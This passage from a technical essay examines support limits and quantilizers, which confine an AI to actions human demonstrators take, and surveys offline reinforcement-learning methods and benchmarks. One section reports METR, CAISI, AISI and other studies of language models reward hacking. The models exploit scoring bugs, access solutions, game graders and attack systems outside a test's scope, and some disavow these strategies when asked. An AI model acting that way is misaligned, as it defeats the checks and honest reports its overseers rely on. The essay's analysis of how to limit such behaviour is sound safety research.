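Carey recorded his own play for Mountain Car and took the pinball games from a public dataset. For Hopper, he recorded 1,462 attempts and a student volunteer recorded 2,273. These add up to 3,735, which is 100 fewer than the total given in the paper. To build each quantilizer, he ranked whole recordings by proxy score, kept the top share and trained a neural network to copy the moves in them. He trained the imitator on all the recordings.

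In all three tasks, the maximizing agent earned a high proxy score but a low true value, and the quantilizers achieved a higher true value. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 also did much better than the imitator, while those with larger q did only slightly better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract states that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but in Mountain Car and Video Pinball it outperformed only the maximizing agent.

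The theorems would have predicted a different order. A quantilizer has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because it is the only task in which the implicit reward has an upper limit. It has no guarantee in Hopper, but human players who leaned forward also tended to hop better, so selecting for lean gave the network better attempts to copy. The small number of recordings may have hurt in pinball, where the top 1 per cent amounts to about four games. Five training runs per method on three small tasks can't settle how well quantilizers work in general, but they do give a designer reason to include plain imitation in any comparison, because an agent that games its score is easy to beat.

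### Harmful things that people do

A support limit works badly when a harmful action is common, as the earlier comparison of actions A to D showed. If people take the useful action B in 8 per cent of cases and the harmful C in 2 per cent, a system with a threshold of 0.01 takes C every time and scores −100. This is the worst case in Carey's theorem. The demonstrators' average hidden cost is 2.2 points (2 per cent of 110), and the system's is 50 times as high.

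Raising the threshold to 0.05 would exclude C and keep B, for a true value of 2. But to choose that threshold, the designer would have to know that people take the harmful action, C, less often than the useful one, B. Many bad habits are more common than the corresponding good ones, and if people took C in 8 per cent of cases and B in 2 per cent, any threshold that admitted B would also admit C.

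Evaluators' reports from 2025 and 2026 of AI models gaming their specifications, or reward hacking, give some idea of how much this matters. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or interfered with the task's set-up. METR found that the models disavowed such strategies when asked. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divides the cases it found into those where models improperly accessed solutions and those where they exploited gaps in automated grading. Many of these tricks are familiar from human behaviour, as when students find an answer key or write what the marker rewards without understanding it.

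The resemblance is even clearer in research work. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models 38 research tasks without telling them to cheat. The models reward-hacked in 30.5 per cent of attempts at open-ended tasks and 2.9 per cent of attempts at narrower ones. The tasks they gamed most often were similar to familiar scientific abuses, such as grading one's own work. Huang and colleagues compare the risk to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the favourable ones. A support limit based on how scientists in general behave might permit much of this reward hacking.

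Other cases are further from what a person taking a test would do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of cybersecurity test runs, with 475 runs per model. Some models searched the web for answers, while others attacked systems that were not the target. AISI calls these lower-bound estimates because its automated monitor may miss cases. Criminals attack systems they have no permission to touch, but a vetted security tester rarely would, so a limit based on testers would block more of these cases than one based on everyone who breaks into computers.

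Most of the documented exploits are the kind of thing people do, but whether a particular one passes a threshold depends on how often the chosen demonstrators do it in that situation. The same move can also be honest in one task and dishonest in another, so a limit that ignored the task would have to either permit or forbid it everywhere. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) recorded suspicious patterns for eight models on twenty programming tasks, and concluded that one pattern, which every model showed on one task, was more reasonably seen as ordinary engineering.

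### One vetted expert or a pool of people

A designer can exclude some human abuses by choosing better demonstrators. Suppose that C is common because one person in a group of 50 does it every time, while the other 49 never do it. In the group's average behaviour it then has a probability of 2 per cent, just as if everyone did it occasionally. With a threshold of 0.01, different ways of combining people's behaviour give these results:

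| Whose actions set the limit | Permitted actions | What the system takes | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vetted expert who never does C | A and B | B | 2 |
| The average of the 50 people | A, B and C | C | −100 |
| The average of 500 people, one of whom always does C | A and B | B | 2 |
| Anything that any one person does more than 1 per cent of the time | A, B and C | C | −100 |
| Anything that at least two people each do more than 1 per cent of the time | A and B | B | 2 |

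With the threshold at zero, the support of a pool is the union of its members' supports. Each new person can add actions but never remove any, so a large enough pool permits almost everything that anyone does. With a threshold on the average, a larger pool is more likely to exclude rare habits, because each person's behaviour counts for less. This excludes the actions of a lone abuser in a pool of 500, but it also excludes an excellent technique that only one surgeon in 500 uses. Permitting only actions that at least two people take has the same drawback on a smaller scale.

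A single expert would take a narrower range of actions than a crowd, and the designer can check one person's conduct far more thoroughly. But an expert may be so consistent that only one action passes the threshold in almost every situation, in which case the system can do little more than imitate. The expert will also have met fewer situations than a pool of people, and the system inherits any bad habit that the vetting missed. Several experts who differ in style but meet the same standard give the system some choice without permitting all the abuses of a crowd.

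Demonstrators' working conditions matter as well as their character. If the shop pays its clerks by star rating, some of them may start buying ratings, and the demonstrations will then include the action the limit was supposed to exclude. Demonstrations are most informative about unstated wishes when the demonstrators have no stake in the proxy score. It may also help to record demonstrators where colleagues can see what they do, although people who know they are being watched may behave better and more timidly than usual.

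When the demonstrations are text, it is hard even to say who the demonstrators are. *Explained Simply*, a forum page on quantilizers, includes the suggestion that a language model could supply the safe distribution before any reinforcement learning. Such a model has learned from fiction, advertising and fraudulent messages as well as sincere advice. The people it imitates include villains in novels, who do things their authors would never do. A designer who wants a limit based on pharmacists' behaviour needs records of what pharmacists do at work, and there are far fewer of these than there are texts about pharmacies.

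### Harmful plans made of ordinary steps

Even with good demonstrators, an AI can cause harm by combining their actions in unusual ways. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and people who reach each step take it one time in five. A threshold of 0.01 on individual steps would permit every step. A threshold of one in a million on whole plans would exclude the plan, because the probability that someone carries out all ten steps is 0.2 to the power 10, or about one in 10 million.

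However, a threshold on plans can easily exclude too much. If people choose equally among five options at each of ten steps, there are about 9.8 million equally likely plans. A threshold of one in a million then forbids all of them, including everything the demonstrators have ever done. To avoid this, a designer can group plans by what they achieve and apply the threshold to each group's total probability. Setting the threshold at exactly zero doesn't help, because it would allow any plan whose ten steps each have a positive probability, however small.

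Pooling is also dangerous if the description of the situation leaves out earlier steps. Suppose one doctor treats a condition with drug X in the morning and drug Y at night, while another uses V and then W. Each treatment is safe, but X followed by W is not. If the description at night includes only the diagnosis and the time, both Y and W are ordinary human choices, and the system may give W after X. Including the morning's drug in the description solves the problem, because neither doctor gives W after X.

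Small deviations in the same direction can also add up. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a system to give insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy score prioritized reducing the cost of insulin, while the true value was the patients' health. One policy stayed close to the base policy at every decision but tended to give slightly less insulin, and its patients' typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. A support limit on single doses would allow something similar, since a system could always give the lowest dose that doctors ever give.

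To catch this, Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by their occupancy measure, which is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. They prove that almost no penalty on differences in action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true value. Their bound for occupancy uses the χ² divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than KL does:

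$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here Δ is the gain over the base policy, σ is the standard deviation under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy score and true value when the base policy is in control. The bound requires that the new policy never take an action in a situation where the base policy would never take it. This support limit applies to both the situations the system reaches and the actions it takes in them.

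In the insulin simulator, the base policy had a true value of −72.6, measured in thousands of points, and unrestricted optimization had −599. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy. The best penalty on occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a system trained directly on true value. Penalties on actions did improve on the base policy in a traffic simulator, so checking each step separately can help. Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at its best weight as judged by true value, which a designer normally can't observe.

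A good weight for the divergence penalty may not exist. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in small grid worlds by comparing a safe policy, a policy that exploited the proxy score, and a real improvement trained on true value. The weight has to be low enough for the improvement to beat the safe policy and high enough for it to beat the exploit. In an invented example, the improvement gains 2 proxy points over the safe policy at a divergence of 4, while the exploit gains 10 at a divergence of 12. The weight would then have to be both below 0.5 and above 1, which is impossible. In many of the tested cases, no weight worked. A support limit on situations has the same difficulty whenever a real improvement takes the system somewhere as unfamiliar as the exploit does.

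### Human actions at machine speed

Some actions are harmless only because people do them slowly or rarely. Nudging a pinball table is an ordinary move, but Carey's agent could do it indefinitely. In the traffic simulator, the proxy score was the average speed of all the cars. The AI-controlled cars raised it by blocking the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely while the cars behind them never moved. Drivers often stop on a ramp for a moment but hardly ever stay there indefinitely. A limit applied to one second at a time may permit every additional second of waiting.

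At the returns desk, a clerk who handles 40 cases a day gives about two cash refunds, so a thousand clerks would give about 2,000 refunds in 40,000 cases. An AI system that handles the same number of cases under a support limit may refund all of them, at a cost of £1.2 million a day. The number of refunds can be twenty times higher because the limit permits any action a clerk might take, however unlikely. The system's speed makes the problem worse. Customers soon learn that every claim succeeds and bring back more kettles. The money may be gone before a manager looks at the accounts, whereas with human clerks the manager would have had weeks to notice.

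The effect of an action can depend on how many times it is taken. In a financial market, the setting of MIRI's example, one sale of ordinary size barely moves the price, but a program that makes thousands of such sales in a minute can start a panic, even though each sale is one a human trader might make.

A designer might respond by including running totals in the description of the situation, so that the limit depends on what a clerk would do after giving 500 refunds that day. But no clerk has ever given 500 refunds in a day, so the demonstrations don't show what a clerk would do then, and a strict reading forbids every action from that point on. In practice, this limits the AI to human speed, which removes much of the reason for using a machine. A separate budget, such as a maximum daily total for refunds, slows the AI less, but it protects only against the kinds of accumulation that the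 designer thought to count.

### Token, message, tool call or plan

Each of these dangers depends partly on what the designer treats as one action. For a language model, the smallest unit is the token. Larger units include a whole message, a tool call (a command to other software, such as to edit a file or make a payment) and a complete plan.

| Unit | Harm that can get through | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
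| Token | Harmful sentences made of common words | Loss of rare but correct words |
| Message | Harmful conversations made of harmless messages | Someone must decide which messages count as the same |
| Tool call | Harmful combinations and repetition | Someone must decide which details of a call matter |
| Plan | Harm from many acceptable plans carried out together | Few human records of any one plan, and the loss of useful new combinations |

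A token limit can reject most of the messages people write and still allow dangerous ones. Suppose that 2 per cent of the tokens people write fall below the threshold, and that these are spread evenly. The chance that a 200-token message contains none of them is 0.98^200, or less than 2 per cent. The limit would reject about 98 per cent of such messages, often because of a name, an order number or an unusual drug. A dangerous instruction in everyday words could still pass.

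A whole message expresses more of what the writer means, but almost no message of any length occurs twice word for word. The designer therefore has to set the threshold on groups of messages with similar meanings, and the choice of groups strongly affects which messages are allowed. If "refuse the refund" is one group, a polite refusal and an insulting one count as the same action. Narrower groups separate them but leave fewer human examples in each.

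Tool calls are often the natural unit for judging harm, because through them the system affects things outside the conversation. But the amount of detail used to compare actions matters here too. An accounts clerk routinely makes payments, but may never have paid a particular sum to a particular supplier. If the limit leaves out the sum and the recipient, it permits theft, and if it requires an exact match, the system can't pay any new supplier.

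Carey's guarantees apply only to the unit of action for which the demonstrations are k-adequate. In his multi-step tasks, he therefore treats an agent's entire policy as one action and measures its value over a whole episode. A designer who limits single tool calls can't use these guarantees to rule out harm that builds up over a day's work. Limiting whole plans comes closer to ruling it out, but people leave far fewer complete records of month-long projects than of single payments. The system must also commit to a plan before it starts or have every revision checked.

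A designer can use two units at once. AISI's monitor, for instance, labels both individual actions and the full sequence of a model's reasoning and actions. Checking each payment against what clerks do, and each day's payments against what a whole accounts department does, would catch some thefts that either check alone would miss. It would also block more legitimate work, such as the payments made on the first day of a large project, when an unusual number of ordinary payments go out together.

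## Estimating the permitted set for physical actions

After choosing the demonstrators and the unit of action, a designer must work out from records which actions to permit. This is easiest when an action consists of a few numbers, such as two drug doses, a steering angle or the torques at a robot's joints. Most of the methods come from offline reinforcement learning, which uses them to avoid actions whose value the system can't estimate. A designer who wants to rule out harm can use the same methods but has to check their results more strictly.

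### Thresholds on density

Any exact steering angle has probability zero, so a limit on steering needs a threshold on probability density. If drivers' steering angles on a gentle bend are spread evenly over a range of 2 degrees, the density is 0.5 per degree within that range and zero outside it.

Unlike a probability, a density depends on the units. A density of 0.5 per degree is about 29 per radian, and for seven joint angles together, switching from degrees to radians multiplies every density by about 2 trillion. A density threshold copied from another project is therefore meaningless unless both projects use the same units.

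A single threshold can also be much stricter in some situations than in others. In an empty car park, drivers might spread their steering evenly over 400 degrees, at a density of 0.0025 per degree. A threshold of 0.01 per degree would rule out all of these actions, even though it permits everything drivers do on the bend. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each situation that keeps the most typical 99 per cent of the demonstrators' actions.

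### Counting doses in sepsis treatment

When an action consists of only one or two numbers, a designer can divide them into ranges and count the demonstrated actions in each. Sepsis treatment is a well-known example. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes sepsis as a life-threatening response to infection, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, with drugs called vasopressors. The right balance between the two is still in dispute, so doctors' choices vary, and a support limit leaves the system more than one option.

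Komorowski and colleagues' AI Clinician, published in 2018, recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis, choosing only among doses that clinicians often gave. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its training data covered 17,083 intensive-care patients. The developers divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 patient states. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* reviews another sepsis model, by Raghu and colleagues, which uses five dose ranges for fluids and five for vasopressors, making 25 possible actions.

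The estimate of β is the number of times doctors gave a dose in a state, divided by the number of blocks in that state. If each patient supplied ten blocks, an average state would have about 228 blocks, or nine per dose combination. A dose that doctors give 1 per cent of the time would be missing from about a tenth of such states. If the rule required at least five occurrences, to guard against data-entry errors, that dose would be excluded in about nine states out of ten.

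The count rule requires only that doctors often gave the dose to patients in the same state, so the AI's recommendation may still differ from what a particular patient received. A study that tested the AI Clinician on doctors deliberately included patients for whom only one of its two suggested doses resembled the actual treatment.

The rule therefore depends heavily on how well the states describe patients. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* compares clinicians with several learned policies that use 25 dose combinations. Clinicians gave no treatment about 25 per cent of the time and avoided vasopressors about 85 per cent of the time. Every learned policy withheld treatment less often than they did. Most clinicians also give two to three litres of fluid before they start vasopressors. If the state leaves out the fluid already given, a system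 can start vasopressors first and still pass the count rule. Doctors may also have treated one patient in ten differently because of something they saw at the bedside that nobody recorded. A system limited by the count rule could then give that treatment to all ten.

The evidence that such policies help patients is weak, because it comes from old records. Raghu and colleagues plotted estimated mortality against the gap between the model's dose and the doctor's, and mortality was lowest where the doses matched. But doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients. If a model recommended the same moderate dose to everyone, its dose would differ most from the doctor's for patients who were already likely to die, which could produce a similar plot. *Artificial intelligence in health care* calls the AI Clinician a proof of concept.

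### Generating candidate actions

Counting recorded actions soon becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Five ranges for each of a robot's seven joints make 78,125 combinations, and most would have no records in any given situation. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), instead trains a model to generate actions like those in the data.

BCQ's generator is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a pair of neural networks. The first compresses each recorded action into a short code, and the second reconstructs the action from the code and the situation. After training, the second network can turn random codes into new actions that resemble the recorded ones. In each situation, BCQ generates several candidate actions, and another network adjusts each one slightly to raise its estimated value. BCQ then takes the action with the highest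 estimate.

BCQ has no explicit threshold, but the number of candidates has a similar effect. If the generator produces an action 5 per cent of the time, that action has about a 40 per cent chance of appearing among 10 candidates and will almost always appear among 100. More candidates therefore give the system more freedom, but they also make a generator mistake more likely. If one output in 1,000 is something no demonstrator would do, a batch of 100 contains such an output about 10 per cent of the time, and the system will pick it if it overestimates that output's value enough.

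If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a generator that blends the two may steer straight into it. Mao and colleagues consider such data, where good actions form several separate clusters, one of the main difficulties in modelling the demonstrator.

BCQ also tends to stay close to imitation, and in Kumar and colleagues' tests it often performed similarly to a plain imitator. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from a single behaviour policy, existing algorithms for learning from fixed data did not outperform that policy.

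### Comparing small samples

Kumar and colleagues' own method, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), lets a separate policy choose actions and penalizes it when its actions look too different from the demonstrator's. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Given a sample of the demonstrator's actions (x and x′) and a sample of the policy's actions (y and y′), it is:

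$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}\;-\;2\,\overline{k(x,y)}\;+\;\overline{k(y,y')}$$

The function k measures how similar two actions are, and equals 1 when they are identical. A bar means the average over all pairs, including each action paired with itself. The first and last terms give the average similarity within each sample, and the middle term subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. BEAR draws the demonstrator's actions from a model fitted to the data, because a dataset rarely contains several actions for exactly the same situation.

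With unlimited samples and a suitable k, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it would be a density constraint. Kumar and colleagues rely on its behaviour with few samples. They compared simulated draws from a bell curve with further draws from the same curve and with draws spread evenly over its main range. With ten or fewer samples, the even spread could have a slightly lower MMD than the further draws from the bell curve. Samples this small give little information about a distribution's shape, though they can still reveal actions far outside its range.

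An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a driver steers left 90 per cent of the time and right 10 per cent, and k is zero for any two different actions. The expected values of MMD² are:

| Policy | 4 samples from each | Unlimited samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the driver | 0.09 | 0 |
| Always steer left | 0.065 | 0.02 |
| Always steer right | 1.665 | 1.62 |
| Always do something the driver never does | 1.865 | 1.82 |

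Copying the driver scores best with unlimited samples, but always steering left scores better with four, so the policy can then abandon the driver's proportions without scoring worse. The two tie at nine samples. The driver steers right one time in ten, yet always steering right scores almost as badly as a novel action. MMD therefore behaves like a support limit only when the better actions are close to common ones.

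Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on simulated walking and running robots, with a million recorded steps per dataset. They used data from three sources:

| Source of the data | BEAR | BCQ | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | Exceeded the data's average return | Did poorly | Often did well |
| A partly trained policy | Beat both other methods by large margins | Often close to imitation | Did much worse than BEAR |
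| A near-optimal policy | Matched the policy's return | Did well | Failed |

Ordinary reinforcement learning worked on random data because random behaviour covers every action, so no action is novel. It failed on near-optimal data, which contains few mistakes to learn from.

They also replaced MMD with KL divergence inside BEAR. The KL version did well on near-optimal data, and on medium-quality data it learned faster for one robot, HalfCheetah. For two others, Hopper and Walker2d, its value estimates tended to diverge. Extensive tuning made it stable, but it still did worse than MMD. Using 4 samples also worked a little better than 10, as the theory predicts.

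Later results are much less favourable to BEAR. In *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured how likely the demonstrator was to take the actions each method chose. They found that BEAR met only a loose limit and did not prevent novel actions effectively. BEAR outscored BCQ in the original tests, but in Mao and colleagues' comparison on 15 locomotion datasets, BEAR scored 581.7 in total and BCQ scored 968.0.

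### Thresholds on an estimated density

Wu and colleagues' method, supported policy optimization (SPOT), estimates the density itself. It trains a CVAE as BCQ does, but uses it to calculate a lower bound on the log density of any proposed action. Ideally, the policy would then maximize estimated value while keeping its action's density above ε in every situation. Since there may be infinitely many situations, SPOT requires only that the average log density over the recorded situations exceed log ε, and turns this requirement into a penalty:

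$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda\log\hat\beta(\pi(s)\,|\,s)\,\big]$$

Q is the estimated value of the action, β̂ is the estimated density, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A policy can meet a limit on average log density and still seriously violate the restriction in some situations. If the limit is −3, a policy whose actions have a log density of −1 in 95 per cent of situations and −40 in the rest passes with an average of −2.95, even though in the remaining 5 per cent it does something the demonstrators would essentially never do. The lowest densities are therefore more informative than the average. Wu and colleagues used the 5th percentile to compare how strictly different methods limited their policies, and SPOT achieved about the best return at each level of strictness.

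SPOT also favours common actions within the permitted set. If the demonstrators take one action 40 times as often as another, SPOT prefers the rarer one only if its estimated value is at least 3.7λ higher. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect in a small grid where the agent can move only right or down. The closer the agent gets to the goal, the less often the recorded policy makes the correct move. SPOT learned the correct moves where they were fairly common but failed to learn them where they were rare.

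The method in that paper, Only Support Constraint (OSC), replaces the sloping penalty with a flat one. Actions above the density threshold get no penalty, and all actions below it get a penalty of about λ. OSC approximates this step with a steep S-shaped curve, because a network can't learn from a step that is flat on both sides.

A flat penalty makes errors at the edge of the permitted set more serious, since a small error in the estimated density can add or remove the whole penalty. OSC therefore estimates density with a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from recorded actions. The model removes noise less accurately from unusual actions, so OSC uses its error to estimate how unlikely an action is. OSC did poorly on many tasks when a CVAE replaced the diffusion model.

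Han and colleagues found a similar weakness in the CVAE. They added random noise to recorded actions and checked whether the estimated density fell as it should. On two walking datasets, the CVAE still gave the disturbed actions too high a density, and their algorithm performed worse there with the CVAE than with a simple bell-curve model. Wu and colleagues found the opposite with SPOT, which did worse with a bell curve, particularly on data of mixed quality. The better estimator evidently depends on the data, and using the noise test to compare candidates before training a policy takes little compute.

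SPOT and OSC both discourage novel actions without forbidding them. Under OSC, the policy scores higher by taking a novel action if that action's estimated value exceeds the best permitted action's by more than λ. A large λ makes this less likely, and in OSC's experiments large values worked about equally well. But a designer who needs a firm limit should also check the density of each action before the machine carries it out, and provide a safe fallback for actions that fail the check.

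### Neighbourhoods of recorded actions

Mao and colleagues use a neighbourhood constraint, which permits any action within a chosen distance of an action recorded in the same situation, without estimating a density. If a doctor gave 500 ml of fluid and the chosen distance is 50 ml, the system may give 450 to 550 ml.

They prove how many records this takes. Let d be the number of dimensions and r the radius. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action in the support lies within r of the permitted set, and every permitted action lies within r of the support, if the number of recorded actions n satisfies:

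$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1}{C_0\,(r/2)^d}\left(\log\mathcal N+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here 𝒩 is the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover the support. C₀ is a constant that is larger when the demonstrator's actions are not sparse in any part of the support.

When r is 0.2, the factor 1/(r/2)^d is 10² in two dimensions and 10⁷ in seven. If C₀ is 1, 𝒩 equals this factor, and δ is 0.05, the condition requires roughly 760 records for a pair of drug doses and roughly 190 million for an arm with seven joints. These figures are for a single situation, and a robot that moves continuously may never be in exactly the same situation twice.

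The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and real actions are often easier to cover. A person's joints move together, so the natural movements of a seven-joint arm may vary in only three or four independent ways. The amount of data the designer needs then depends mostly on this smaller number. In practice, Mao and colleagues' algorithm, adaptive neighborhood-constrained Q-learning (ANQ), also relies on neural networks to generalize between similar situations.

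ANQ varies the radius, searching more widely around recorded actions that did worse than average and less widely around good ones, because poor data leave more room for improvement. This suits a system that seeks high returns, but it is questionable as a safety limit. It gives the system the most freedom around the demonstrators' apparent mistakes, where a nearby action may be even worse. If the purpose is safety, the radius should depend on how far a dose or a steering angle can change without changing its effects.

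Mao and colleagues' argument that a density constraint ties a system to the overall quality of its demonstrator rests on a bound. If the KL divergence between the policy and the demonstrator is at most 2κ in every situation, then:

$$\text{return of the policy}\ \le\ \text{return of the demonstrator}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\kappa}$$

R_max is the highest possible reward per step, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

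The bound is informative only for very small divergences. With γ at 0.9 and R_max at 1, no policy can have a return above 10, but the added term, 200√κ, exceeds 10 when the divergence is above 0.005. For comparison, a policy that always chooses an action the demonstrator takes half the time has a divergence of 0.7. The evidence against density constraints is therefore mainly experimental.

### Moving between kinds of limit

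Han and colleagues' scale from support limits through KL constraints to imitation, which they call continuous constraint interpolation, has a single setting, λ. The policy has the form:

$$\pi_\lambda(a|s)\ \propto\ e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\,\beta(a|s)^{\lambda/\alpha}$$

The fixed number α controls how widely the policy spreads its choices among good actions. If λ equals α, the policy is the KL solution. As λ grows, the policy concentrates on the demonstrator's most common actions. At λ = 0, the demonstrator's probabilities no longer matter, and only training on recorded actions keeps the policy within the demonstrator's support.

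Suppose two actions have equal estimated values and the demonstrator takes them 90 and 10 per cent of the time. At λ = 0, the policy takes each half the time. At λ = α, it copies the demonstrator's proportions, and at λ = 2α, it takes the more common action 99 per cent of the time. Even at λ = 0, there is no threshold for how often the demonstrator must take an action, so the policy is as likely to take an action that the demonstrator takes once in a million cases as any other with the same estimated value.

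Their algorithm, automatic constraint policy optimization (ACPO), raises λ during training when the average log density of the policy's actions is below a target and lowers it when the average is above the target. In their experiments, λ typically rose early, when value estimates were poor, and declined later. That pattern makes sense when the danger is a wrong value estimate. A designer worried about harms that the reward omits would want a minimum value for λ, since better value estimates don't reduce those harms.

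### Benchmark scores

Most of these papers use D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets for simulated robots. D4RL scales scores so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert gets about 100. The table gives total scores for nine locomotion datasets and for six in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze. For comparison, it also includes TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to ordinary reinforcement learning, and IQL, which learns only from recorded actions.

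| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | Mazes (6 datasets) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 467 | 92 |
| BEAR | 309 | No comparable result |
| BCQ | 602 to 648, depending on the paper | No comparable result |
| TD3+BC | 677 | 120 |
| IQL | 692 | 392 |
| SPOT | 773 | 360 |
| ACPO | 803 | 432 |
| ANQ | 808 | 442 |
| OSC | 818 | 374 |

The newer methods clearly beat imitation and TD3+BC. The differences between ACPO, ANQ and OSC on locomotion are too small to rank them, as OSC's total has a reported spread of 21 points. In the mazes, which require a system to join parts of different recorded routes, IQL did better than both SPOT and OSC. Mao and colleagues also tested methods on expert data mixed with random data and on maze data with part removed, and ANQ generally performed better than SPOT in both tests.

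Han and colleagues also tested ACPO on NeoRL2, a newer benchmark with tasks modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare. ACPO scored a total of 512 over seven tasks, compared with 449 for the best competing method and 426 for the recorded data. On one task, SafetyHalfCheetah, it scored 67, below the data's 74.

These scores measure return, so they can't be used to judge whether a limit is safe. A method can score well while often taking actions outside the support, if those actions work in the simulator. The D4RL locomotion data also come from trained agents, so the results are little evidence of how well a method captures human behaviour. Wu and colleagues chose the strength of SPOT's penalty by trying several values in the simulator. They acknowledge that this is often impractical in real applications, and a hospital, for example, couldn't test a range of values on patients.

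### Libraries of driving trajectories

A simpler approach in self-driving research is to collect the paths that people drive and let the planner choose among them. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that scores a fixed library of trajectories, each describing where the car would go over the next few seconds. The planner learns from human driving and from rule-based programs that evaluate trajectories in simulation. Separate parts of its network predict separate scores, such as collision risk and progress along the road. The system won the NAVSIM driving challenge.

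*Drive-JEPA* (2026) describes building such a library with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar trajectories and represents each group by its average. The resulting library has 8,192 trajectories, each made up of eight points along the car's path, or at least 16 numbers. In 16 dimensions, the leading factor in Mao and colleagues' condition would be 10¹⁶. A library of thousands can still be useful because a car's speed and turning circle rule out most combinations of eight points.

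Beyond a certain size, a larger library seems to add little. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists overall NAVSIM scores of 89.0 for a version with 4,096 trajectories, 91.0 for one with 8,192 and 90.8 for one with 16,384. The versions differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. If k-means groups rare manoeuvres, such as emergency swerves, with gentler ones, averaging may remove them from the library.

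Restricting a planner to a fixed library of trajectories is a weaker limit than restricting it to the support in a given situation. The library contains sharp left turns because people make them at junctions, but they remain available on a motorway, where only the scores stop the planner from choosing one. One of Hydra-MDP's scores measures similarity to what the human driver did in the same scene, but the planner weighs it against the others. A designer could turn this score into a support limit by removing every trajectory whose similarity is too low before comparing the rest.

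Even then, the car might go the wrong way, because turning left at a junction is normal human driving even when the route goes right. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* therefore adds a score for following the navigation command to the existing scores for safety, progress and comfort.

*Drive-JEPA* uses its library only in training. A simulator scores all 8,192 trajectories in each recorded scene, and the best ones become examples for a planner that generates its own proposals. The planner can therefore learn from several good paths in each scene, rather than only the recorded one the driver took. But nothing confines the finished planner to paths that people drive. A designer could restore that limit by rejecting any proposal too far from the nearest trajectory in the library, which would be a neighbourhood constraint on whole paths.

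## Estimating the permitted set for text

Text is easier to limit than movement in one respect. A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 or more, and computes a probability for every option, so an engineer can read off the estimate of β directly. But the number of possible replies is vast, and most sensible replies longer than a few words have never been written before. A limit on text therefore has to permit many new sentences while excluding those people would not write.

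### Why a threshold on whole replies fails

The last step in a language model turns a score z for each token x into a probability, using the softmax:

$$\hat\beta(x|s)=\frac{e^{z_x}}{\sum_y e^{z_y}}$$

A softmax never outputs zero because the exponential of any number is positive. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the imitator's strict support contains every possible reply, including a page of random characters.

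Training also discourages models from assigning zero probability to any token. The training loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model that ruled out a word would incur an enormous loss the first time a person used it. Researchers have proposed replacements for the softmax that can output exact zeros, but a model would still have to learn which tokens should get zero probability.

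A threshold above zero has the opposite problem. Suppose the model gives each token of an ordinary reply a probability of about one in four. A 200-token reply then has a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰. A threshold ε of one in a trillion would forbid almost every normal reply longer than about 20 tokens. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹³⁰ would admit the 200-token reply, but it would also admit short gibberish, because ten tokens with a probability of one in a billion each have a joint probability of 10⁻⁹⁰.

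Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens removes the effect of length. The limit then applies to the average bits per token, and the 200-token reply passes because its average of 2 bits per token is ordinary. However, some text with very few bits per token is nothing like what people write.

### Repetitive text can score higher than human text

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared human writing with text from GPT-2 Large, an early language model. The model continued the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens, using several ways of choosing the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several of the most probable partial texts at once, and full sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. The paper reported perplexity, 2 raised to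 the average number of bits per token.

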